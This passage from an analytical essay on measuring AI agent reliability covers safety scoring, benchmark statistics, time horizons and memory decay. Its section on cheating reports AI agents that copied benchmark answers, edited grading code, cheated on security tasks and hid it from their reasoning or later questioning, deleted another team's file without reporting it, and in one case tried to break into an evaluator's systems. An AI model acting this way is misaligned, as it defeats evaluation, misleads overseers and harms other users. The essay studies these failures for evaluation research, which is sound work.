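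Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in to a persistent customer. The factor of four is rough because it is based on about 65 runs per agent, with five runs per task. Most of the runs in which an agent gave in were presumably already counted as failures, since an improper refund leaves the wrong data in the database. But pass^5 doesn't reflect that GPT-4 Turbo's failures included many more that a customer could cause on purpose. Once customers learned that persistence works, such failures would become more common than in the test.

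### How Princeton measures severity

Pass-or-fail scoring counts a wrongly sorted list and a wrong refund as one failure each. It can also pass a run that breaks a rule but reaches the right final state. In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, a caller wants to change a booking and volunteers the booking reference, so the agent skips the required identity check. The caller is the account holder and the booking ends up correct, so the run passes. If the agent skips the check every time, its pass^k is perfect, even though anyone who guesses a booking reference can change a stranger's flight.

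To capture such cases, Rabanser and colleagues score safety from the transcript:

safety = 1 − P(violation) × E(severity given violation)

P(violation) is the share of runs in which the agent broke at least one rule. E(severity given violation) is the average severity of those runs. A run's severity is that of its worst violation, which is 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. An agent that breaks a rule in 10% of runs, always with medium severity, scores 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

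For the airline tasks, the rules cover unauthorised changes, correct amounts of money, identity checks and attempts to talk the agent out of the policy. The newest leading models broke these rules much less often than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for all models, and high-severity violations were rare.

The severity scale is somewhat lenient. GPT-4o, the language model that judges the transcripts, rates each error from 0 to 10. Its instructions describe ratings of 6 to 8 as high and give exposure of personal data as an example, but the formula counts ratings above 5.5 and up to 8 as medium. A leak of a customer's data can therefore receive half the maximum weight. This may partly explain why so few violations count as severe.

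### Whether an average can show a rare disaster

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score. They argue that an agent would still look good on average if it behaved safely 99% of the time and caused a catastrophe in the other 1%, so they treat any decline in safety as a separate barrier to deployment.

The same argument applies inside the safety score, because that is an average too. Consider three agents that each make 1,000 runs for a shop:

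| Agent's violations in 1,000 runs | Severity | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Misfiles 40 returns | 0.25 | 0.990 |
| Sends 10 large refunds to the wrong people | 1 | 0.990 |
| Deletes the customer database once | 1 | 0.999 |

The agent that destroyed the database gets the best score, partly because the worst possible harm on this scale counts only four times as much as a minor one. If the shop measured harm in dollars instead, with $5 for a misfiled return and $1 million for the database, the average loss per run would be $0.20 for the first agent and $1,000 for the third. An average can reflect a rare disaster if the weights are realistic and the disaster occurs during the test.

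A test of 26 tasks with five runs each has 130 runs, and a failure that happens once in 1,000 runs has an 88% chance of not appearing in any of them. If it does appear, it lowers the safety score by less than 0.01. Scoring safety separately stops good consistency from making up for bad refunds, but a safety threshold based on 130 runs would still pass most agents with such a fault.

A count of the most severe violations, with an upper limit on their rate, would be more informative than the average. But by the rule of three, 130 runs without a severe violation are compatible with a rate as high as 2.3%. A shop would need a safeguard other than the test to prevent the agent from deleting databases, such as giving it no tool that can do so.

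### Passing by cheating

An agent can also satisfy the grader without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Kirgis and colleagues collect examples from several benchmarks. Web agents have found the benchmark's answers online and copied them. Coding agents have looked up a bug's fix in the project's later history, and some have changed the grading code to report success.

If an agent cheats successfully on every run, for example by reading the answer from a file, its pass^k is 100% and its consistency is 1. Its robustness may be perfect too, because rewording the request doesn't stop it from reading the file. Cheating can therefore raise all the usual reliability measures, and repeating the runs doesn't reveal it.

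Cheating can raise scores substantially. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited runs by 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, in which an agent must break into a test system and find a hidden string called a flag. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but it fell to 26.1% without the runs in which the agent had cheated, for example by searching the internet for a published solution. Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it, and a few models cheated more.

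In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that every model it checked on similar tasks attempted to cheat. Four of the models had rates between 9.1% and 14.1% over 475 runs each, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. These rates can't be compared directly with the inflation that Kouremetis measured, because AISI counted failed attempts too. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results and knows of no successful cheat in those results.

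Cybersecurity tasks may encourage this behaviour, since they ask an agent to break into systems. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published results for more ordinary work in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It tested 20 models in 25 scenarios and measured the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

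Chance can't explain a difference that large, but it could explain many of the smaller ones. Claude Opus 5.5's rate was 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so they stay out of training data, which also makes it harder for others to check its labels. It pays for the public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers.

Gray Swan counts other kinds of overstepping as cheating, besides fooling a grader, so the tracker's 62.8% rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash is not the share of the model's passes that are false. In one scenario that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. A grader that measured only free space would have passed the run.

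Like pass@1, a cheating rate averaged over scenarios doesn't show whether an agent always cheats in some scenarios or sometimes cheats in all of them. Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times, so its data could give a rough answer.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that it matters whether a success would survive a small change in the surroundings, because a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will do elsewhere. Some people would object that finding a shortcut is a skill. That objection is unconvincing for the agents that copied the benchmark's answers, because a customer's request comes with no answers to copy. It is more convincing for a coding agent that finds a fix in a project's history, because a developer whose project already contained the fix would be glad to have it. Even so, the run would be poor evidence that the agent can repair a new bug.

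### The cost and errors of reading transcripts

Kirgis and colleagues argue that reading a few transcripts closely is worth more than additional runs. A long run can fill a transcript with millions of words, though, and an evaluator with a fixed budget might prefer to spend it on more tasks. For errors in the answer key, close reading is clearly the better choice. Five runs of 50 tasks by 13 agents make 3,250 runs, but a wrong key affects every run of its task, so a careful reader may need only a handful of transcripts per task. More runs of that task would never expose the error. Cheating and severe mistakes take more reading to find because they can occur in any run.

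Language models can do the reading at that scale, but they make mistakes of their own. In the τ-bench audit, the two models found nearly all of the faulty tasks and also condemned many sound ones:

| Judge | Tasks flagged | Faulty tasks found, out of 25 | Sound tasks wrongly flagged, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 9 |

Dropping every task that GPT-5 flagged would have discarded nearly half of the good ones. But both models worked well for deciding what a person should read.

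False alarms are a greater problem when the behaviour is rare. If an agent commits 5 serious violations in 1,000 runs and a judge wrongly flags 2% of the harmless runs, the judge raises about 20 false alarms, so at most a fifth of its flags are correct. A person can check 25 flagged transcripts in an afternoon, but a violation rate taken straight from the judge would be about five times the true rate. Rabanser and colleagues rely on GPT-4o's labels for their safety scores and list human validation as future work. Their finding that newer models break fewer rules probably holds, because the differences were large, but the exact rates are less certain.

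In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) plants loopholes in command-line tasks and has software detect when an agent uses one, so no judge is needed. This detection is reliable for the planted loopholes, but someone would still have to read the transcript to catch an agent that finds a different one.

A transcript may also include the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) quotes an agent that reported a set of tests as converted after noting in its reasoning that it had removed one of them. But the reasoning does not reliably show why an agent did something. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for these actions, because it decides when to write out its reasoning. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be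 cheating and then took it anyway.

Asking the models afterwards worked no better, because they did not reliably admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half of the time. AISI treats its figures as a lower bound because the language model it uses to scan transcripts misses some cases. It learned of one of the most serious attempts from another source. After a faulty setup made a task impossible, the agent wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert.

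## What experiments with longer tasks found

Most of the runs described so far were short. Longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong, so its success rate should fall as tasks get longer. How fast it falls depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance that an agent that hasn't failed yet will fail in the next stretch of a run.

### The constant-hazard model and time horizons

The simplest assumption is that the hazard rate never changes. If an agent completes half of all tasks of length h, then half of its surviving runs fail in each further stretch of length h. Its success rate on a task of length T is

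success(T) = 0.5^(T/h)

The length h is the agent's 50% time horizon. METR, which publishes the best-known time horizons, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, not by how long the agent takes.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers. If the hazard is constant, an agent with a 27-hour horizon has a 2.5% chance of failing in each hour's worth of human work. It would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 8.7 hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 23 minutes.

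METR itself doesn't assume a constant hazard. It fits a logistic curve to success against the logarithm of human time, which gives

success(T) = 1 / (1 + (T/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls. METR also publishes the horizon at 80% success. A forum user, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes its figures for GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. A constant hazard would have put the 80% horizon at 44 minutes. The two published figures imply a β of about 0.81. If an agent with a 27-hour horizon had the same β, its horizons at higher success rates would be well below the constant-hazard ones:

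| Success rate | Constant hazard | Logistic curve with GPT-5's β |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.9 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 6 minutes |

The logistic curve is flatter than the constant-hazard curve, predicting more failures on short tasks and more successes on very long ones. At 108 hours, it predicts 24% success, compared with 6% under a constant hazard.

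Neither figure in the bottom row deserves much trust. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted an earlier METR data set of 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming a straight line. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty for AI hardly changed with length. Both 99% figures fall in that range, where a difference of a few minutes has little bearing on an agent's chance of success. A few tasks with faulty answer keys could also make a 99% success rate unattainable.

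### How much the 27-hour figure can bear

Few tasks in METR's suites have been long enough to measure long horizons well. In January, METR (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had timed people on only 5 of them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), by a METR researcher, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November update added longer tasks.

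The human times are uncertain as well. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that if these times were systematically off by as much as people usually differ from one another, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The trend's doubling time is much more robust, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

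An agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours can also have a much higher or lower chance than 50% on a particular 27-hour task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a finding from Fithian's study that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were unanimous, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Like Agent B in the earlier example, the agents mostly solved a task every time or never.

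This makes long tasks look better on pass^k than the constant-hazard model suggests. If every task of a given length were equally hard, succeeding four times in a row would be as difficult as completing one task four times as long, so the 50% horizon for pass^4 would be four times shorter than the ordinary one. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría that found the pass^4 horizon was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter on average. At that ratio, a 27-hour horizon would shrink to roughly 11 or 12 hours instead of 6.75.

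### A benchmark with four lengths of task

METR's curve combines tasks of every length into one fit. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, sorted 396 tasks into four groups by estimated human time, with equal numbers of software, web research and document tasks in each. Ten open-weight models attempted every task three times in each of two scaffolds, for 23,392 completed runs. These are the results for the simpler scaffold, ReAct:

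| | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | 120 min or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, all tasks | 76.3% | 59.8% | 50.5% | 52.1% |
| Partial credit, software | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Partial credit, web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Partial credit, documents | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Software scores fell by half while document scores barely changed, probably because the time a task takes a person is a poor measure of how much work it takes an agent. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, because the person spends most of that time reading. A software task that takes a person just as long needs 15 to 25 calls.

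Khanal and colleagues capped even the "very long" runs at 50 or 70 steps (the paper gives both figures). They also stopped a run once the model had read 120,000 tokens of input. If that total counts the conversation again each time the model rereads it, a 40-step run could average only 3,000 tokens of input per step. Some failures on the longest tasks may therefore come from these limits rather than from mistakes.

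The paper proposes four measures:

| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Reliability decay curve | pass^k for each length group |
| Variance amplification factor | The variance of success rates across tasks in the two longer groups, divided by the variance in the two shorter groups |
| Graceful degradation score | The weighted share of a task's subtasks that the agent completes |
| Meltdown onset point | The first step at which the agent's recent tool calls become unusually varied |

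The partial credit in the results above comes from the graceful degradation score, the most useful of the four. For example, an agent asked to repair a slow database query earns 0.25 for finding the cause, 0.35 for a working fix, and 0.20 each for keeping the data intact and passing the tests. A pass-or-fail grade would give the same result to an agent that missed only the last step and one that did nothing. The score is less suitable where partial work does harm, such as a refund issued without the matching return.

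Khanal and colleagues define the reliability decay curve with pass^k but plot pass@1, and they also rank the models' "reliability" by pass@1 on the longest tasks. The results therefore show how success falls as tasks get longer, but not how consistency does. The headline success rates may not be averages of the three runs. All 40 rates correspond to a whole number of the 99 tasks in each length group, which suggests that each task received a single verdict. Another table in the paper gives nearly the same averages, so the decline itself is not in doubt.

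### Variance and "meltdowns"

Khanal and colleagues report that the four best models have variance amplification factors of 2.37 to 2.60, while the other six have factors of 1.26 or below. They call a high factor a "capability signature" and advise developers to prefer models that combine a high factor with high success on long tasks.

The factor adds almost nothing to the success rates. If an agent always solves some tasks and never solves the rest, the variance across tasks is exactly p(1 − p), where p is the average success rate. Qwen3 32B succeeded in 72.7% of runs on the two shorter groups and 48.8% on the two longer ones, so the ratio should be about

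(0.488 × 0.512) / (0.727 × 0.273) = 1.26

which is the reported value. For the other nine models, the same calculation comes within 0.35 of the reported factor. The best models have high factors because they succeed on over 90% of the shorter tasks, which leaves very little variance to divide by. A model that succeeded 94% of the time at every length would have a factor of 1, and one that never failed a long task would have a factor of 0. The advice to look for a high factor would count against both, although they would be more reliable than any model in the study.

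A more basic fault of the meltdown measure is that it misses agents stuck calling the same tool over and over, though this is one of the signs of losing track of a task that it is meant to catch. It computes the entropy of the last five tool calls, a measure of how varied they are, and signals a meltdown when the entropy has risen and exceeds 1.711 bits. An agent stuck on one tool has an entropy of zero. Five calls exceed the threshold only if they include at least four different tools, which can happen during normal work, such as when an agent searches the web, opens a page, reads a file and writes another.

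Khanal and colleagues found the most meltdowns in some of the best models they tested, which they call a paradox. They counted meltdowns in 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs on the longest tasks. They suggest that strong models try more ambitious strategies, which sometimes end in meltdown. A simpler explanation is that strong models use more kinds of tools. They leave the comparison with hand-labelled runs to future work, so nobody yet knows how many of these meltdowns were real.

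### Whether success falls faster than a constant hazard predicts

*Beyond pass@1* also concludes that reliability falls "super-linearly" as tasks get longer, meaning faster than it would if the chance of error at each step were constant. The paper assumes that a medium task has twice as many steps as a short one and a long task four times as many. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, so a constant chance of error would predict success on 0.758⁴, or 33%, of long ones. It succeeded on 22.2%.

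The same calculation for all ten models gives a different result. Six did worse than predicted on medium tasks, but eight did better than predicted on long ones. DeepSeek V3, for example, was predicted to fall from 92.9% to about 74% but scored 84.8%. Success drops early and then levels off, and the average rises slightly between the two longest groups. If the decline were accelerating, the drops would get larger as tasks got longer.

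When task length is measured in human time, success declines much more slowly than a constant hazard would predict. Suppose a typical short task takes a person 3 minutes and a typical long one takes 75. At a constant hazard per human minute, DeepSeek V3 would succeed on 0.929²⁵, or about 16%, of the long tasks. Its success falls either slightly or far more slowly than the constant-hazard model predicts, depending on how time is measured.

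The paper attributes a faster fall to positively correlated errors, since a confused agent tends to stay confused. But if the error rate at each step stays the same, positive correlation slows the fall. If each step goes wrong with probability ε, the chance that two steps both go right is (1 − ε)² plus the covariance between their errors, so a positive covariance raises it. With ten steps and a 5% error rate at each, independent errors leave 60% of runs clean. If an error at one step always meant errors at all ten, 95% would be clean. Errors that occur together spoil fewer runs, which is also why clustered failures improved pass^8.

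Persistent confusion makes recovery harder after a first mistake. But runs without mistakes can become rare faster than a constant hazard predicts only if the chance of a first mistake rises during the run or longer tasks are harder from the start. The paper's data suggest that the longer tasks are harder. GLM-4.5 Air stopped before completing the first subtask in 1% of short runs and 25% of very long ones. Khanal and colleagues read this as a sign of correlated errors, but an agent that fails at the first subtask has had little time for errors to build up.

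Khanal and colleagues recommend splitting a long task into short ones and estimate that this could raise DeepSeek V3's success rate from 79.8% to 92.9%. But the higher figure would be the rate for a single short piece. If a very long task needed four such pieces, the chance that all of them succeed would be 0.929⁴, or about 74%, below the 79.8% without splitting. Splitting helps if something checks each piece and allows another attempt. With one independent retry per piece, all four pieces would succeed about 98% of the time.

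The second scaffold gave the agent a scratchpad for notes, which the software inserted into the prompt at every step. It helped none of the ten models on the longer tasks. The paper's summary says that such memory "universally" hurts, but the paper classes the effect on four of the models as neutral. The largest loss was 0.14 in partial credit. The run limits may have caused part of the loss, since the notes used up steps and input text.

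### What horizon curves can show about hazard

If tasks differ in difficulty, a horizon curve can make a constant hazard look like a falling one. Suppose an agent attempts equal numbers of two kinds of task, with a 50% horizon of 1 hour for one kind and 16 hours for the other. Its hazard is constant within each kind, at 50% per hour for the harder tasks and about 4% for the easier ones. Across both kinds, 27% of runs fail in the first hour, 20% of the remaining runs fail in the second, and 7% of those still going after four hours fail in the fifth. The failure rate falls because most runs on the harder tasks fail early, not because the agent improves.

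Zhao proves that METR's kind of curve can't show that an agent's hazard declines as a task goes on, though researchers have drawn that conclusion from such curves. Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that agents have a constant hazard per human minute, which fitted METR's early data well. In 2026, after others had fitted more flexible curves, he concluded that the hazard declines during a task. But when β is 1 or less, any curve of METR's kind could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard, and equally from tasks that each have a falling or rising one. Only a β above 1 shows the direction, because it requires a rising hazard.

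Readers can check this from two published numbers, because β is at most 1 exactly when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes is 18% of its 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the question remains open by METR's figures. But Zhao selected and weighted METR's tasks differently and estimated a β of 1.11 for GPT-5, which would imply a rising hazard. A conclusion about how agents fail shouldn't depend on such choices about selecting and weighting tasks.

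Repeated runs help because they show how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If the hazard is constant, succeeding in both of two runs of a task is as hard as succeeding in one run of a task twice as long, so pass^2 at four hours should equal the ordinary success rate at eight. If the hazard rises during a task, the second half of an eight-hour task is harder than a new four-hour run, and pass^2 at four hours will match the success rate at some length below eight. If the hazard falls, the matching length will be above eight. The comparison works even when tasks differ in difficulty, provided that the mix of difficulty is the same at every length and that runs of a given task are independent.

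Zhao applied the method to two public releases of METR's data and found no evidence of a falling hazard. In the older release, the results suggested a rising hazard for all five leading models, even when Zhao compared only runs launched at different times. In the newer release, that stricter comparison suggested a rising hazard for three of five leading models. When Zhao used every pair of runs but kept only tasks with measured human times, the results suggested a rising hazard for none of ten models. Runs that fail together for a shared reason would also push the estimate towards a rising hazard, and Zhao's test for such dependence would have missed it if it were moderate.

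### When the same steps get harder

All of these estimates rest on what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, that the beginning of a long task is as hard as a short task of that length. METR's data can't be used to test this assumption in general, because they record only whether a run passed at the end, and each task has only one length.

Zhao therefore built a task with a 24-step version and a 48-step version. The model receives a starting number and two lists. At each step it multiplies its last result by a number from one list and adds a number from the other. The 24-step version is the first half of the 48-step version, so the correct answers to those steps are the same. Qwen3-8B attempted 100 problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the shorter version and 573 of 800 runs of the longer one.

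The result held in three further experiments on new problems. gpt-oss-20b, tested at lengths of 48 and 96, lost 31.5 percentage points on the shared steps. It gave no readable answer in 69 of the 800 longer runs, but counting all of these as correct on the shared steps still leaves a loss of at least 22.8 points.

Much of the effect came from the longer lists in the prompt. For Qwen3-8B, lengthening only the lists, by 144 tokens, lowered performance by 11.5 points, while asking for more results from the same lists made little difference. For gpt-oss-20b, both changes clearly hurt performance. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct 24th result and posed the second half as a new task, its error rate returned to about the level of a short task. This supports breaking work into pieces, provided that something verifies the intermediate result before the next piece begins.

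The hazard also rose within individual runs. If it were constant, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would equal the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the first experiment, the chance of getting all 48 right was lower than that by about 50 percentage points on average. This comparison uses two points in the same run, so it shows without relying on the prefix assumption that the hazard can rise for at least some problems of this kind.

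The models in these experiments had no tools to use and nothing to recover from, so the effect may differ in size for agents. Horizon data still call for the same caution, because an end-of-task score doesn't show whether an agent's performance declined during a long task or the task was harder from its first step. Benchmark designers could find out by generating tasks of several lengths with the same opening and recording whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint.

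### When successful and failed runs part

Comparing runs of one agent on one task removes differences in difficulty altogether. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, did this with Toolathlon, in which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times. Tasks took about 20 turns of tool calls on average. The 2,286 pairs of model and task with all three runs divide as follows:

| Result of three runs | Pairs of model and task |
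|---|---|
| All succeeded | 286 (12.5%) |
| Some succeeded and some failed | 515 (22.5%) |
| All failed | 1,485 (65.0%) |

For each task, Lee listed the tools used in more than half of the successful runs by models from other families. A run's adherence to this list is the number of tools it shares with the list, divided by the number of tools that appear in either. When a model had both successful and failed runs on the same task, adherence was higher in the successful runs, by 0.060 on average.

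The difference was close to zero a tenth of the way through the runs, not statistically significant halfway through, barely significant at three quarters, and clear only at the end. Lee also found that after a call to an unusual tool, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual too. Lee concludes that failing runs drift gradually and that the results rule out one bad early decision as the cause.

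The evidence for late separation applies only to the choice of tools. The measure ignores the inputs an agent gives a tool, so an agent that opens the wrong customer's order on its second call still has perfect adherence. Yao and colleagues found wrong details like this among the τ-bench failures they read. Differences are also hard to detect early in a run, when an agent has used few tools.

In Lee's own example, two runs of the same model make the same first five choices. One finishes the task in six steps. The other fetches a web page in the wrong format, then makes 32 more calls outside the usual set without ever writing the required file. The runs diverge less than a fifth of the way through the failed run.

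It is also uncertain whether drift causes failure or results from problems earlier in the run. Chance determines which runs go well, but it doesn't vary adherence independently of everything else in a run. An agent may use unusual tools because it has already made a mistake. Lee acknowledges that an unobserved factor could cause both the drift and the failure, and proposes an experiment that would branch runs partway through and correct only some of them.

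Until someone does this, the benefit of the suggested remedy is an estimate. Lee calculates that restarting the third of runs with the lowest adherence at the three-quarter mark would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%, assuming each restarted run reaches the adherence of a successful one. Across all the mixed pairs, 49% of runs succeeded, so an ordinary fresh start might gain only about half as much. A deployed monitor would also restart many runs on tasks that the model always fails, and a restart can't reverse a refund that has already gone out.

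### Which failures need length, and whether they are disappearing

Most of these failures also occur in short tasks. Lee found that drifting from the usual tools was more strongly associated with failure in shorter tasks, perhaps because shorter tasks leave less room to recover. An agent with a constant 2.5% chance of error per hour will fail eight-hour tasks more often than one-hour tasks, even if it makes the same kinds of errors in both. The clearest exception is Zhao's finding that the same steps become harder when they are part of a larger task. Long runs can also hit limits on steps or text that short runs never reach.

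Ordinary failures quickly become rarer as horizons lengthen. If the hazard is constant during a task, doubling the horizon halves the hazard, and Kinniment and colleagues put the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. Under that assumption, an agent would need a horizon of about 550 hours, 20 times today's best, to complete 99% of eight-hour tasks. If the trend continued, agents would reach that success rate in about 16 months, or about 23 months with the flatter logistic curve implied by GPT-5's figures. These estimates extrapolate well beyond the measured tasks, but they make it hard to argue that errors must always accumulate too fast for long work.

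Better models in Lee's data were also more consistent. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed at least one of three runs on every task it solved at least once, while Claude Opus 4.5 did so on 47% of the tasks it solved at least once.

Progress has been slower on work that a program can't check. In METR's update, models also designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six leading models met the standard expected of employees on the group's own tasks.

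The gap between benchmark results and real work may be very wide. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark trends with data on work inside OpenAI and Google, and the reported ratios imply 80% horizons of only about 12 and 9 minutes. These ratios are shaky because the benchmark figures are extrapolated from another index rather than measured by METR. Some real requests are also impossible to complete, and if these made up more than a fifth of requests at every length, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon. Still, uncertainty about the shape of the curve is unlikely to explain all of the difference between minutes and hours.

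Part of the gap may arise because the tests supply the context an agent needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are self-contained, and compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer with little background could do in two hours. Most real work draws on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project. An agent without this background may fail a short job that an experienced employee finds easy.

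Every run of a longer task also starts from the same point. Khanal and colleagues give each run a fresh copy of the files, and each of Lee's three runs starts from the same task state, with no notes or memory from the previous run. Longer tasks therefore test whether an agent can cope with its own mistakes for the rest of a run, but not how those mistakes would affect the next run.

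## What experiments with memory kept between sessions found

Many deployed agents start each session, or period of use, with memory from earlier ones. A shop's agent may save notes, files or a summary at the end of each conversation and read them at the start of the next. What it does in session 50 then depends partly on what it wrote in the previous 49.

### How a fresh start hides a failure

Suppose Mei Davis, who returned the water bottle, places an order in March, and the agent saves a summary that includes her address on Elm Street. In April, while asking about a refund, she mentions that she has moved to Oak Road. The agent updates its summary but keeps the Elm Street line. In June she orders another bottle and asks the agent to send it to her home. The agent finds Elm Street in its summary, confirms the order and sends the parcel to her old address.

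A tester who ran the June request eight times from a fresh start would miss the problem, because the agent would have no summary to rely on and would ask for the address each time. Its pass^8 could be 100%, yet it could fail all eight runs with the faulty summary loaded.

The agent's memory after each session depends on the memory before it and on the new conversation:

M(t+1) = U(M(t), H(t))

Here M(t) is the memory at the start of session t, H(t) is the conversation in that session, and U is the software and model that update the memory. Repeated fresh runs measure the agent's success with an empty memory, but Davis's order depends on its success with the memory it has in June. That could be lower, or it could be higher because a correct note would save her from repeating her address.

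Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this gap and list two open questions about it in their research agenda: how an agent's memory and files drift away from the facts, and how to measure reliability over sessions of several hours or days. They note that existing benchmarks cover episodes lasting minutes.

### Four ways memory gets worse

In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) measured this decline with a benchmark called AgingBench. A program generates histories of 50 to 200 sessions in six settings, such as a lifestyle assistant and a project manager's records. It plants facts in ordinary conversations, along with later changes to those facts and similar facts about other people. The correct answer at any session follows from what the program planted, so code can grade the replies.

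The researchers tested ten memory systems and six models. Their main experiments used 50 sessions, or about 122,000 tokens. They planted the facts in the first eight sessions and asked about them at ten checkpoints from session 8 to session 50. They distinguish four mechanisms:

- Compression: the memory loses details when the model summarises or rewrites it. The measure is the share of facts missing from memory at session 50.
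- Interference: similar entries crowd out the right one, such as the addresses of other customers named Davis. The measure is the fall in accuracy between sessions 8 and 50 on facts that are still in memory.
- Revision: the agent answers with an old value after a change. The measure is the share of changed facts for which it gives a version other than the current one.
- Maintenance: an operation on the agent, such as replacing the model that updates its memory, removes facts it had kept. The measure is the extra share of stored facts lost, compared with a paired run without the operation.

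These are the losses for six of the ten systems when GPT-6 Luna both maintained the memory and answered the questions:

| Memory system | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search over the raw conversations | 0% | 37 points | 54% | 0% |
| MemoryOS | 0% | 22 points | 85% | 0% |
| SimpleMem | 0% | 11 points | 9% | 0% |
| Notebook that the model edits itself | 9% | 3 points | 6% | 18% |
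| Summary rewritten after every session | 56% | 21 points | 13% | 24% |
| Latest session in full, older ones summarised | 97% | 17 points | 4% | −1% |

Systems that keep everything rarely lose a fact, but several often return an outdated one. The two kinds of summary mostly give the current value of a changed fact but lose many facts that never changed. The 17 points of interference in the last row mean little, because they are based on the few facts that survived.

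One case shows how a summary can lose a fact. In session 4, a user mentioned a favourite cosmetics brand. At session 8, the brand appeared 40% of the way through the agent's summary. As the summary grew, the mention moved towards the end, reaching 93% by session 30. The summary then exceeded its word limit, and the software cut the excess from the end, including the brand. In another run, GPT-4o mini deleted 86 notes from its notebook in a single update, leaving five.

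Zhu and colleagues' table supports their conclusion that no system is best against all four mechanisms, but some combinations of model and memory system come close to avoiding all four. With Claude Haiku 5.5, neither the notebook nor SimpleMem had a loss above 6% on any measure. The large losses in summaries also depend on the researchers' decision to limit each summary to 2% of the length of the history it replaced.

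### Replacing the model that maintains the memory

For the maintenance test, the researchers replaced the model that updates the memory at session 30 and kept the same model for answering questions. The largest loss occurred when Claude Haiku 5.5 replaced Claude Haiku 4.5 in the system that keeps only the latest session in full. By session 50, the memory had lost an extra 64% of the facts it had held at session 8, compared with a run that kept Haiku 4.5.

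The newer model, Haiku 5.5, condensed more heavily than Haiku 4.5. When each model used this system alone from the start, Haiku 5.5 lost 88% of the facts and Haiku 4.5 lost 30%. An upgrade can also help. When GPT-6 Luna took over a notebook from GPT-4o mini, it kept 21 percentage points more of the stored facts than GPT-4o mini would have.

The exact sizes are uncertain. The 64% comes from 12 generated histories, and the paper gives no measure of its spread. For the 24% loss in the table above, the standard deviation across 18 histories is 50 points, so the average could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to nearly 50%. Search systems and those that store separate extracted facts lost almost nothing in any replacement.

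After upgrading its model, a team would normally rerun its benchmark with each run starting fresh. The new model might score higher on pass@1 and pass^8 but still delete customer information the old one had saved. To catch this, the team could copy the live memory, let the new model maintain the copy for several sessions, and ask the same factual questions before and after those sessions.

### Finding the stage that failed

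The agent could have sent Davis's parcel to Elm Street for three reasons. It may never have saved the new address, it may have saved it but not found it, or it may have read both addresses and chosen the wrong one. Zhu and colleagues separate these causes by asking the same questions under three conditions:

1. The agent uses its memory as usual.
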